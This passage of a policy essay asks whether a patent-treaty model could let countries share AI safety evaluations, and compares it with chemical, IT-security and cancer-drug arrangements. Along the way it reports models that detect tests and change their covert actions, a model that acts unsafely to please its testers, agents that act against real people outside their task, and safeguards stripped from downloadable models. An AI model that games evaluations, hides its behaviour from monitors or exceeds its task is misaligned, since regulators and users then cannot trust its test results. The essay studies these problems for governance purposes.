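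Downloadable models weaken national control further. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone with suitable computers can run a copy. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated American companies' use of Chinese downloadable models. The Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's finding that the newest model from China's Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools without human help. The developer judged it on par with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release only five months earlier.

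The committees' Republican chairmen are campaigning against Chinese models, so their account needs to be checked against another source. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two leading downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

A patent applicant has to apply to a country and pay a fee, whereas a downloadable model is available in every country unless somebody blocks it, and the government may find no supplier to deal with. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb and the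 food delivery company DoorDash both told congressional committees that they had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them, so a law against buying Chinese AI services would not apply to either company.

Criminals can download the same models. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks within days. The committees cite public reports that the attacker used a hacking tool developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. Even if the Korean government had blocked DeepSeek's own service, the attacker could still have run a copy of the model. CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, argues that Chinese systems create risks abroad in this way even when no one in Beijing takes any action.

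Many decisions about AI mainly affect the country that makes them. Governments choose which models their ministries and schools use, and a model that gives bad medical advice in Portuguese mainly harms people who read Portuguese. According to the committees, companies that run Chinese models on American servers greatly reduce the risk of sending user data straight to China. A shared report would help with such choices, and K could also learn from it that its hospitals' computers need repairing quickly. But the dangers that AI institutes work hardest to measure, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, cross borders easily, so the condition fails for them.

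### The thing examined stays the same after filing

After filing an international application, an applicant can change the claims only within the original description.

A developer can also freeze one version of a model for testers, but few people may ever use that version the way the testers did. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, while Anthropic was still changing the model. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes these dates from the model's system card, Anthropic's published account of its tests.

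Third parties modify downloadable models after release. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the model-sharing site Hugging Face held more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. A report on the original model might be little help in assessing a derivative whose maker had removed the safeguards, and the House committees say removing them costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

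Even an unchanged model gives different results in different settings. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) treats behaviour as a product of the model, the software around it and the context of use. It cites the British institute's work on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The measured score differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the user's message was phrased as a question. By contrast, the 2021 application for a drug patch describes the same membrane to every examiner.

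Search reports go out of date too, because applicants amend their claims. But a national examiner can compare the new claim with the old one and see what has changed. A government can check whether two copies of a model are identical by comparing digital fingerprints of their weights, but if the fingerprints differ, somebody has to test again to find out whether the difference matters. Developers could file updates for retesting, but the makers of 100,000 derivatives will not. A careful report would remain true of the version tested, so the condition holds in part.

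### The thing examined behaves the same during the examination

AI models sometimes behave differently because they are being examined, unlike an invention such as an electric kettle. This may be the deepest difference between AI evaluation and patent examination.

Many models can now tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real conversations and coding sessions, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three companies' families of closed models. In June, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no sign of test detection to near the American level within months.

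This ability matters to a government only if the model then acts differently, and there is conflicting evidence on whether it does. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that Apollo ran with OpenAI on OpenAI's model o3. The researchers edited the reasoning that the model writes before it acts. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated about being tested, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

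In Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, reviewers instead used tools for reading the model's internal states. They linked its awareness of a test to some choice it made in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gave little idea of how much this awareness affected behaviour, or in which direction.

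Other results are more reassuring. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. The models did worse in the tests, whereas models on their best behaviour would be expected to do better. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and wrong descriptions of what the test measured shifted its performance substantially in opposite directions. Some poor scores may therefore come from models wrongly guessing what the tester wants.

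*SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where its reasoning mentioned a possible test and in 39% of the others, but the paper reports that such mentions had no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, the model wrote that the setting was simulated and that refusing might be the correct response, but it poured the dangerous liquid because it thought the testers probably wanted that.

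It takes only a modest gap between tests and real use to reverse a decision. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential, ED, as the rate of some behaviour in test-like conditions minus the rate in ordinary use:

ED = P(test) − P(use)

Suppose a model schemes against its users in 5% of tests and a government accepts up to 10%, so the model appears to pass. If it schemes 20 percentage points more often in real use, ED is −20 and the true rate is 5 − (−20) = 25%. The apparent pass is wrong whenever ED is below the test result minus the limit, here 5 − 10 = −5 points. The invented model in the four-country example broke rules in 6% of the behaviour tests, and three of the countries had a limit of 10%, so a rise of just over four points in real use would put it above their limit. Removing the talk of tests from o3's reasoning raised its covert actions by 11 points, though that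 was a different model and a different measure.

Vishwarupe and colleagues give a simple proof that averaging more test runs cannot solve this. If one model always shows a behaviour in tests but never in real use, and another shows it half the time in both, weighting the two settings equally gives both models the same score of one half.

This problem affects some findings less than others. If a model breaks into a simulated company network, it has shown that it can, whether or not it thought it was being tested. Such a result is like an X document, which a national examiner can read and then rely on. A finding that a model behaved well is more like a search report that lists only A documents, because the reader has to trust the searcher. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of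 a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test. The same paper also cites research in which models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on their behaviour.

Sharing tests could make the problem worse. If every authority ran the same minimum set, developers and models would have more chances to learn what those tests look like. Tests from twenty separate institutes would at least be harder to predict. The condition holds well for evidence that a model can do something, but poorly for evidence that it will not.

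### Everyone can inspect the evidence

Prior art is public by definition, so any national examiner can read the 2021 application and decide whether the searching authority was right about it. The PCT application itself is secret at first but is published soon after month 18.

The developer of a closed model earns money by keeping the weights secret, and nothing requires it to disclose them by a set date. This limits what outside testers can establish. Anthropic looked for signs that Claude Mythos Preview had detected a test. According to Apollo Research, the model openly mentioned a test 0.8% of the time, while tools that read its internal states found unspoken signs 6.5% of the time. An institute that could see only what the model wrote would have missed most of these cases. Vishwarupe and colleagues rank kinds of evidence by the access each requires. Outsiders can measure a model's behaviour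 with ordinary paid access, but they generally need the developer's cooperation to study its internal states.

Dangerous findings are also hard to share, since an institute that discovers how to get past a model's biology safeguards should not publish the method. Even the House committees' report on Chinese models has a classified annex. A distant government might therefore receive a score for a dangerous ability without the questions, transcripts or model it would need to check that score.

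Apollo Research argues that testers can have deep access without compromising trade secrets if they work in isolated, secure environments. This is plausible, though Apollo sells evaluations and would benefit from the access. Such environments would address secrecy only between the developer and the testers. Governments that later read the report would be no better able to verify it unless they could send their own experts into the same environment.

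The condition holds in part for downloadable models. Any capable institute can get the weights and repeat the test, but the dangerous details are still secret. The condition fails for closed models, which include the strongest.

### The offices agree on what to look for

The PCT could define novelty and inventive step in a sentence each because the member states already had similar ideas about what deserves a patent. Even so, the three large patent offices that Petit and colleagues studied often reached different results on the same invention. Sharing a search requires less agreement than reaching the same result, because the searcher only has to find documents that someone might consider relevant.

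AI institutes have reached rough agreement on how to run some tests. According to UK AISI, the British institute, their network completed its first guidance document in time for this year's meeting in Seoul, about 20 months after it began. The guidance does not set a limit on how much of a dangerous ability is too much, but under a PCT-style treaty each country would decide that for itself.

Testers agree most closely on cyberattacks, where they can see whether the model got into the network. American and British testers now seem to reach compatible conclusions about Chinese models. According to the House committees, NIST judged Zhipu's newest model the most capable downloadable model for cyber operations released so far. The British institute found that a Zhipu model matches recent closed ones, which fits with that judgement. In 2024 the two countries' tests of OpenAI's o1 had pointed in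 opposite directions, so some of the recent agreement may reflect better methods, or simply that the models have become unmistakably good at hacking.

Agreeing on behaviour is much harder. The House committees worry about Beijing's influence on how a model answers questions, while China's assessment checks for answers that threaten state power. Testers from the two countries would probably mark the same answer about Taiwan in opposite ways. Even within one company, Hsu and Arnesen found that scores on safety tests depended heavily on what the model took the test to be about. Institutes that wanted to share such results would first have to agree on what counts as a pass and how clearly to explain that to the model, so the condition holds only in part.

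### There is time to use the report

National examiners usually begin work on a PCT application at least 18 months after the international filing.

Anthropic published its system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, released Mythos 5 in June, and had released Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 by 12 November. If Anthropic had filed the preview model under the PCT's timetable, national governments would begin to consider it in October 2027. If downloadable models caught up in the four to seven months that the British institute measured, a model with similar hacking ability would by then have been available for anyone to download for 11 to 14 months.

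The PCT's long wait exists mainly for applicants, who want to delay paying for translations, and a treaty on AI could drop it. Tests can also be quick. UK AISI reports that France's institute advises testers with limited resources to start with light tests and go deeper only if the first results suggest a problem. A short report a week or two before release might well be possible.

But the time is saved by cutting or shortening the steps that would make other governments trust the result, such as comments from a second institute or a top-up test in a government's own language. Apollo Research received its second version of Claude Opus 4.6 two days after the first. According to Ivanov's post, Apollo could not properly assess the model's alignment because the model was so aware of being tested. Nobody could resolve a problem like that and consult several countries within days.

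Testing can also stop altogether. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the aftermath of a cyber test in which AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, outside their task. The institute reported the incident in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. It had to tighten controls on internet access, monitor tests as they ran and rethink their design, and it could not resume most testing until around the start of October. Such a pause is manageable for a national institute. But if the institute were the lead authority for every member of a treaty, a developer might release a model during the pause, and no member would have a report on it.

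This condition does not hold for frontier AI. A faster process could still produce a useful report, but national governments would have little time to consider it before the model was in use.

### Mistakes can be undone

A court can cancel a bad patent years after an office granted it, which lets competitors enter the market. Customers may have overpaid in the meantime, but the damage is mostly financial. An applicant who loses an application through an error after WIPO has published it, however, generally cannot start again, because the publication is itself prior art.

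The position is reversed with AI. A government that restricts a model too severely can change its mind, as the United States did in June 2026 when it lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models after 18 days. The delay costs money and may lead to some deaths if the model would have helped doctors, but the model still exists. Some mistaken approvals can also be corrected. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, as Anthropic did that month, but any data that criminals had already stolen with the model's help would stay stolen.

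Nobody can recall published weights. The House committees compare Chinese models with Huawei and ZTE equipment. A congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, and Congress later had to provide $5 billion to remove it from American networks. Equipment stays where engineers install it, but people can copy a model, rename it and build it into other products. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports the committees' warning that removing Chinese models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

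According to Prokerala, DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, but its six-month estimate for a replacement covered only one model embedded in a larger system. Companies can replace a model when they have a reason to, but criminals have no such reason, and no government knows who holds copies. The condition holds in part, because governments and developers can correct a mistake about a hosted model but not one about weights that are already public.

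### Examiners' hours are what is scarce

The argument for sharing patent searches is that it saves skilled people's time. Any office with an examiner, a database and a few free hours can search for the hospital pump article, so the shared report saves it work that it could have done itself.

AI institutes are also short of skilled people, but more staff alone would not be enough, because testers also need access to the model. Apollo Research wants outside testers to have at least the model's unedited reasoning and internal states, a version with weaker safeguards, and permission to train the model further. When a developer has built a tool that suppresses a model's awareness of being tested, Apollo wants outsiders to have it too, because testers without it may see better behaviour than the developer saw. Developers grant this access voluntarily and sometimes withhold it. *OpenAI and Anthropic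 could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the British institute for the second time in a month.

In one way this strengthens the argument for a shared report. Developers will not give forty countries access to their models' internal states, and the risk of theft would grow with each one. They might give it to two or three well-protected institutes. A country that received those institutes' findings would gain information it could not otherwise get, rather than saving 20% or 30% on its own work.

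It also leaves that country unable to check the report. The share of the work it redoes, t in the cost formula, would be nearly zero whether or not it trusted the report. It would be as dependent on the report as the smallest patent offices are on the authorities' opinions, and unlike those offices, it could not even read the cited documents. The condition holds in part, because expertise is scarce in both fields but access is a problem only for AI.

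### Rival states can share the work

The PCT has survived a great deal of hostility between its members. The United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to it when it opened in 1978. Russia's and Ukraine's offices both remain searching authorities. In July 2018, the United States put new tariffs on Chinese goods, partly over complaints about intellectual property. That same month, American and Chinese examiners began helping to write the same search reports in the five-office pilot.

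Rival countries could cooperate under the PCT because they gave away very little. The invention was going to be published anyway, and an old journal article about a hospital pump has no military use. If the Chinese examiner found a better document than the American examiner did, both countries benefited.

Testing a strong hacking model produces knowledge that helps attackers as well as defenders, and the United States has been cautious about sharing it even with Britain. *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reported in September that the White House wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared new models with partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies". The Straits Times reported on 12 October that the policy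 had been reversed, less than three weeks after the first reports, which suggests that the alliance still matters. But under that policy, a developer that wanted to cooperate with the treaty's lead authority would have had to choose between it and the American government.

Cooperation with China would be much harder. The House committees accuse Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy the models' abilities. A government that believes this will not give Chinese testers a version of its best model with weakened safeguards. Much more of Chinese developers' work is public, but the committees mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

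The rivals could still share two kinds of work. The first is testing models that anyone can download. The British institute needed nobody's permission to test GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and a Chinese institute could repeat the tests on the same weights. The second is research on measurement. American and Chinese developers now both have models that detect when they are being tested, and a better way to catch this would give neither country a weapon. China is not a member of the institutes' network, so the two sides would need another place to work together. The condition holds for these narrower tasks, though not for unreleased models.

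## Would another way of sharing assessments fit better?

The PCT places few obligations on the patent offices that receive a report. They can copy it, redo it or ignore it. Governments share technical assessments on stricter terms in some other fields, and several researchers have proposed stricter terms for AI. Regulators of chemicals, buyers of secure IT products and regulators of cancer drugs each draw the line between shared and national work differently.

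### Chemicals: regulators must accept the data

A company that wants to sell a new pesticide has to pay for tests of its effects on people, animals, soil and water. The full set costs about €21.5 million, according to the OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management*. If every country insisted on its own methods, the company would have to repeat many of the tests for each market.

In 1981 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), most of whose members are rich countries, adopted a binding decision to prevent this through a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data. According to the summary in the OECD's *Council acts on mutual acceptance of data*, data that a laboratory in one member country produces under the OECD's rules "shall be accepted" in the others for assessing risks to health and the environment. The OECD's Test Guidelines describe how to carry out each test,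 and its Principles of Good Laboratory Practice govern how a laboratory organises, records and reports its studies.

Each country still draws its own conclusions. A regulator can't reject a rat study just because it took place abroad, but it can read the study and ban a pesticide that its neighbour allows. The OECD's *Guidance for Receiving Authorities on the Review of the GLP Status* covers how to check whether a study followed the laboratory rules, but not how to interpret the data or assess risk.

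A patent examiner who doubts an X document can read it, but a regulator can't confirm the result of a rat study, or a score on an AI test, without repeating the experiment. The members therefore have to trust the laboratory that ran the study, and they have built a system for checking laboratories.

National inspectors visit laboratories and audit studies. Since 1989 the duty to accept data has applied only between countries that run such inspections, as a Government of Canada document explains. According to the OECD's *Good Laboratory Practice and Compliance Monitoring*, teams from other countries evaluate each national inspection programme every ten years, and in 2022 they made seven visits, including to South Korea, India and France. Countries outside the OECD can join on the same terms, and the OECD lists seven that have, including Brazil, India and Thailand. A country has to accept data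 only for the types of product that the national inspection programme covers.

The OECD puts the net saving from its whole chemicals programme at €309.5 million a year, using data from 2016 to 2018. Pesticides account for about two-thirds of it, and the calculation is easy to follow. Companies launched 11 new pesticides a year, so testing each one once cost €236.5 million. They sold them in an average of 3.5 regions. The OECD assumed that without the system, regulators in each of the other 2.5 regions would have rejected 35% of the data, and companies would have had to repeat those tests:

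2.5 × 35% × €236.5 million = €206.9 million

On these figures, the system saves the companies 47% of what they would otherwise have spent. The 35% rejection rate comes from a survey of pesticide manufacturers, who benefit from the system. The OECD considers it conservative, since it implies that regulators would have accepted 65% of data produced by somebody else's method. If they would have rejected only 20%, the saving would fall to €118 million. The calculation also assumes that a company that registers a pesticide in one region registers it in all of them.

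By contrast, governments' use of harmonised review reports on pesticides saved only €2.2 million a year. Nearly all the savings came from sharing tests rather than sharing the work of reading and judging them.

The system's weak point is that laboratories can cheat. In October 2019 a German television programme accused LPT, a large contract laboratory in Hamburg, of manipulating studies. *Dangerous Confidence in "Good Laboratory Practice"* (2020), from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, says that LPT was officially certified for good laboratory practice and that the falsification reportedly went back to 2005. *Animal welfare provisions and good laboratory practice* (2020), from Germany's risk assessment institute, BfR, adds that LPT lost its operating licence at one site, where authorities were investigating suspected breaches of animal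 welfare rules.

LPT had done some of the studies in an earlier assessment of the weedkiller glyphosate. In March 2020 the European assessors said that they would reject its studies if fraud was proven or serious doubts arose, but that there was only a suspicion so far (Ctgb, *AGG about fraud suspicion*, 2020). The duty to accept data therefore has exceptions. But journalists, not inspectors, raised the alarm, and under Mutual Acceptance of Data a false study can enter the assessments of dozens of countries at once.

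For the invented AI model in the four-country example, a rule like this would require all four governments to accept that testers got past the biology safeguards in 12 of 300 attempts. Country L could still refuse the model because the top of the range is 7%, and country M could still allow it. Country K could not demand a repeat of the 50 network break-ins merely because foreigners had run them. In the earlier cost formula, the repeated share t would fall to zero for those tests, so sharing would save effort even with only two countries if the joint tests took no more effort than one country's own.

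Before that could work, AI institutes would need something like the OECD's Test Guidelines. The nearest equivalent is a set of principles from the institutes' network, which the AI Security Institute has published. Under these principles, evaluators should explain their methods and choices well enough for others to replicate the results, and set out the uncertainties behind any claim about real-world effects. The principles are sensible but too general to serve as instructions for running a test.

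### IT security: members accept certificates, up to a point

Governments and companies that buy firewalls, smart cards or encrypted disks often want proof that a competent examiner has checked the products. The Common Criteria are an international set of security requirements and evaluation methods for such products. The manufacturer pays an approved laboratory to evaluate a product, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate.

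Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, the other members accept that certificate. An earlier version of the arrangement, available on the Common Criteria portal, says that each participant "should recognise" the others' certificates. A participant could decline in a particular case if recognition conflicted with its national law. Members therefore share a finished judgement that the product meets its stated requirements, whereas chemicals regulators share only the data.

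The members limit which certificates they recognize. Evaluators can examine a product at seven levels of depth, from EAL 1 to EAL 7. A higher level means a more thorough examination, not necessarily a safer product. The arrangement of 2000 covered certificates up to EAL 4. Its replacement, ratified in September 2014, covers them only up to EAL 2, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, from BSI, Germany's IT security agency. The replacement also covers certificates based on a collaborative protection profile, which is a detailed list of requirements and tests for one type of product, written jointly by experts from several countries.

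So after 14 years the members accepted less from one another in general, but kept fuller recognition for products with an agreed test. This makes sense if they trusted a foreign result only when two laboratories would have tested the product in much the same way. Writing the tests takes continual work. The Common Criteria's *News and Events* page shows, for example, that in late 2025 the group responsible for disk encryption was asking for public comments on changes to individual test steps.

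Members also check one another more directly than the PCT's searching authorities do. Before a country can issue certificates that the others recognise, experts from existing members observe its certification body at work on real products. Members then reassess it periodically. A country that cannot meet this standard, or doesn't want the expense, can join to use other countries' certificates without issuing its own, as Cyprus did in August 2025. A government without an AI institute could join an AI arrangement in the same way.

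There seems to be no estimate of the savings comparable to the OECD's. A manufacturer selling in ten member countries saves nine certificates only if all ten governments would otherwise have required their own. It does not get that saving above the agreed level, where countries make other arrangements. The EU now has its own certification scheme built on the Common Criteria, and CSEC, Sweden's certification body, has published procedures for running the two side by side.

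The limit on depth would matter a great deal for AI, because the tests that governments most want to share are the deep ones, in which specialists spend weeks trying to get a model to help with a biological weapon. These tests depend on the testers' skill and judgement, so two institutes could easily do them differently. If AI institutes followed the Common Criteria's example, they would recognise one another's results on standard tests that a computer can mark, and each would still do the deep ones itself.

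### Cancer drugs: regulators work at the same time

In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began Project Orbis, in which a company applies to several countries' regulators at about the same time for approval of an important cancer drug. The regulators review the applications together, then each makes its own decision. By 2020 the FDA's partners were the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, according to the FDA's own account, *Project Orbis*. They exchange information under confidentiality agreements and meet every quarter to discuss how the programme is going.

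In its first year the programme received 60 applications for 16 projects, which led to 38 approvals. JD Supra's *First Year of Project Orbis* reports that the partners received applications a median of 0.6 months after the FDA, and took about as long as the FDA to approve them. *Project Orbis to Accelerate Patient Access to Innovative Cancer Therapies*, a review of 54 submissions approved by the FDA, puts the median time to approval at 4.2 months, compared with 6 months for the FDA's priority reviews and 10 for its standard ones. The 6-month figure is the fairer comparison, because all the first year's applications qualified for priority review.

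Switzerland's regulator, Swissmedic, has compared its Orbis applications with other cancer drug applications. The percentages below come from Swissmedic's *Project Orbis*. The times are from the same analysis, as reported in *Project Orbis*, a summary by the software company IntuitionLabs.

| | Orbis applications | Other applications |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap between filing in the US and in Switzerland | 33 days | 168 days |
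| Median review time in Switzerland | 236 days | 314 days |
| Same decision as the FDA on new active substances | 88% | 82% |
| Approved in Switzerland, including new uses of existing drugs | 77% | 76% |

Adding medians gives only a rough estimate, but the Swiss decision seems to come about seven months sooner under Orbis. Nearly two-thirds of the gain comes from companies filing earlier in Switzerland, and the rest from a quicker review. Companies also choose which partners to include, so they may pick drugs and countries where they expect little trouble.

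The approval rates suggest that the Swiss did not become more lenient. Their decisions on new substances agreed with the FDA's a little more often, but a 6-point difference in such a small sample could be chance. The two regulators diverged more on new uses of existing drugs.

Other countries gained less. A second IntuitionLabs article cites research in which reviews shortened by more than 90 days in Switzerland and Singapore but lengthened slightly in Australia, Brazil and Israel. Approval also does not guarantee that patients get the drug, because somebody has to pay for it. Ontario is starting a programme in 2026 to fund priority cancer drugs sooner, and *Project Orbis*, a study of Swiss and Canadian data, looks at how the two might work together.

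Under Orbis, several competent regulators read the same application and can question one another before any of them decides. This is how Orbis checks quality, without inspectors or appointed authorities. AI institutes could do the same. If the American and British institutes had compared their methods while they were testing OpenAI's o1, they might have found out why their hacking results conflicted, or at least explained the conflict in their report.

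But every Orbis partner needs enough experts to do a proper review, so a country without them gets nothing from the arrangement. An AI version would also require the developer to give each partner access to its model. And although 4.2 months is much shorter than the PCT's 30 months, it is still much longer than a developer is likely to wait.

### Certifying countries instead of models

Chemicals regulators, IT buyers and cancer drug regulators can all be more permissive than their neighbours. If governments copied any of these arrangements for AI, K's hospitals would still be exposed to a hacking model that N had released.

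*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an arrangement aimed at this problem. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries that had written them into law and could enforce them. It would not certify companies or models. National regulators would deal with the companies, and each country could choose its own legal method.

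The standards might require each country to license data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, the development of any model trained with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and the firms that train such models. Member countries would refuse imports whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to export chips to those countries.

The idea comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how each country oversees its airlines and publishes the results. If the American aviation regulator finds that a country falls short of the international standards, it can stop that country's airlines from flying to the United States. The organization cannot punish anyone, but few governments want to lose access to the American market.

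The proposal goes further by suggesting that a country might have to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. Normally, punishing a country that breaks an agreement takes political effort, and each member would rather leave it to the others. With the restrictions already in law, members would instead have to make an effort to avoid punishing it. Trager and colleagues admit that this could make the agreement more brittle, since the departure of one large market might lead others to leave.

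In the four-country example, the members might agree that a model able to break into 62% of simulated company networks should at first go only to approved users. N would then lose its certificate if it released the model to everyone. K would benefit from N's stricter rule without testing anything itself.

For this to work, the members have to agree on a minimum, which the PCT deliberately did not require. They might not even know all of one another's existing rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) covers only civilian rules, partly because governments often don't publish their rules on defence and national security, so any count of those rules would be incomplete.

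Trade restrictions are also a poor fit for software. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to develop further. A country can turn away an aircraft, but it has no obvious way to stop someone downloading a model from an uncertified country.

They also expect trouble between the major powers, whose interests differ on AI. Those powers broadly agree about aviation, and the existing nuclear states all want to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. With AI, some governments might treat the organisation's monitoring as a way to learn about their rivals' companies, which is one reason the proposal leaves contact with companies to national regulators.

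Two of the proposal's authors worked for Microsoft, which may have had its own interest in consistent rules across markets. They hoped governments would agree on the structure within six months of a global summit on AI, but three years later no such organisation exists.

### Later proposals for AI

Some later work keeps the idea of binding rules but gives AI institutes a larger role. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews the earlier proposals, including this one, and recommends a treaty for models above a computing-power threshold. A network of AI institutes would oversee audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The institutes would therefore both assess a model and decide what happens to it, which the PCT's drafters took care to prevent.

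Under the proposal in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, institutes would eventually test high-risk models independently, but national regulators would decide whether to allow their release. A regulator that was not satisfied could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Unlike the PCT, the proposal would require developers to take part.

The proposal closest to the OECD's system covers only the EU and the United Kingdom. *Looking ahead* (2025), from Oxford University's AI governance researchers, sorts the work of the European AI Office and the British institute into what they could do jointly, what they should make compatible, what they could share, and what each should keep to itself. The two bodies could align their methods so that each recognised the other's risk measurements but kept some freedom over the thresholds. They could also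 run a common register of AI incidents but separately monitor the most sensitive ones, such as cyberattacks on AI companies.

Other proposals rely on private testers. Scale AI's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI* announced an agreement with the American institute under which developers could test a model once and, if they wished, share the results with institutes around the world. Scale AI, which has a commercial interest in the idea, would be much like a contract laboratory in the chemicals system. The LPT case suggests why somebody would have to inspect it.

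*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues for independent certification, which could build on the evaluations, monitoring logs and incident records that developers already produce. Connecticut passed a law in June 2026 to pilot this approach, with independent organisations assessing whether AI systems meet goals set by the state. The paper concedes that certification may change little if buyers don't care about it. In other industries, certification became important when markets and governments gave people a reason to want it.

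A certificate from Connecticut would still need recognition elsewhere. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) suggests using the international networks of accreditation bodies, which check whether laboratories and certifiers are competent, but says the networks must first extend their work to AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that compares countries, counts membership of these networks as part of a country's ability to cooperate on AI. But a country can belong because its laboratories test cables or drinking water competently, which is little reason to trust its tests of AI agents.

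There is also no single body whose tests everyone would recognise. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards*, from an American think tank, describes competing efforts by Japan and the G7, the EU, the United States and the United Nations. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called for a US-led forum, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supports an American standards body. Common Criteria members could agree on narrow tests for disk encryption because they had already settled on one set of criteria.

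### How the arrangements compare

The table sets these arrangements beside the PCT. The last two columns describe what each would do for AI if governments copied it.

| Arrangement | What members share | How binding it is | Who checks quality | Weakness of the PCT it would remedy | Weakness it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCT | A search report and an opinion | Not binding | Mainly the searching authorities themselves | None | Repeated work, weak outside checks, delay, and no protection from permissive countries |
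| OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data | Test data | Members must accept properly produced data but draw their own conclusions | National inspectors, whom foreign teams evaluate every ten years | Repeated tests and weak outside checks | Permissive countries; fraud that inspectors miss |
| Common Criteria | Certificates | Members accept them up to a set depth, or for an agreed type of product | Approved laboratories, certification bodies and experts from other members | Repeated routine tests and weak outside checks | Repeated deep tests; permissive countries |
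| Project Orbis | Applications and discussion during the review | Not binding | Each regulator's own staff, who can question their partners | Delay between the shared work and national decisions | Repeated work; no help for countries without experts |
| Jurisdictional certification (proposed) | Minimum rules for national regulators | Members restrict trade with countries that fail | An international body that audits countries | Danger from permissive countries | No shared findings about a particular model |
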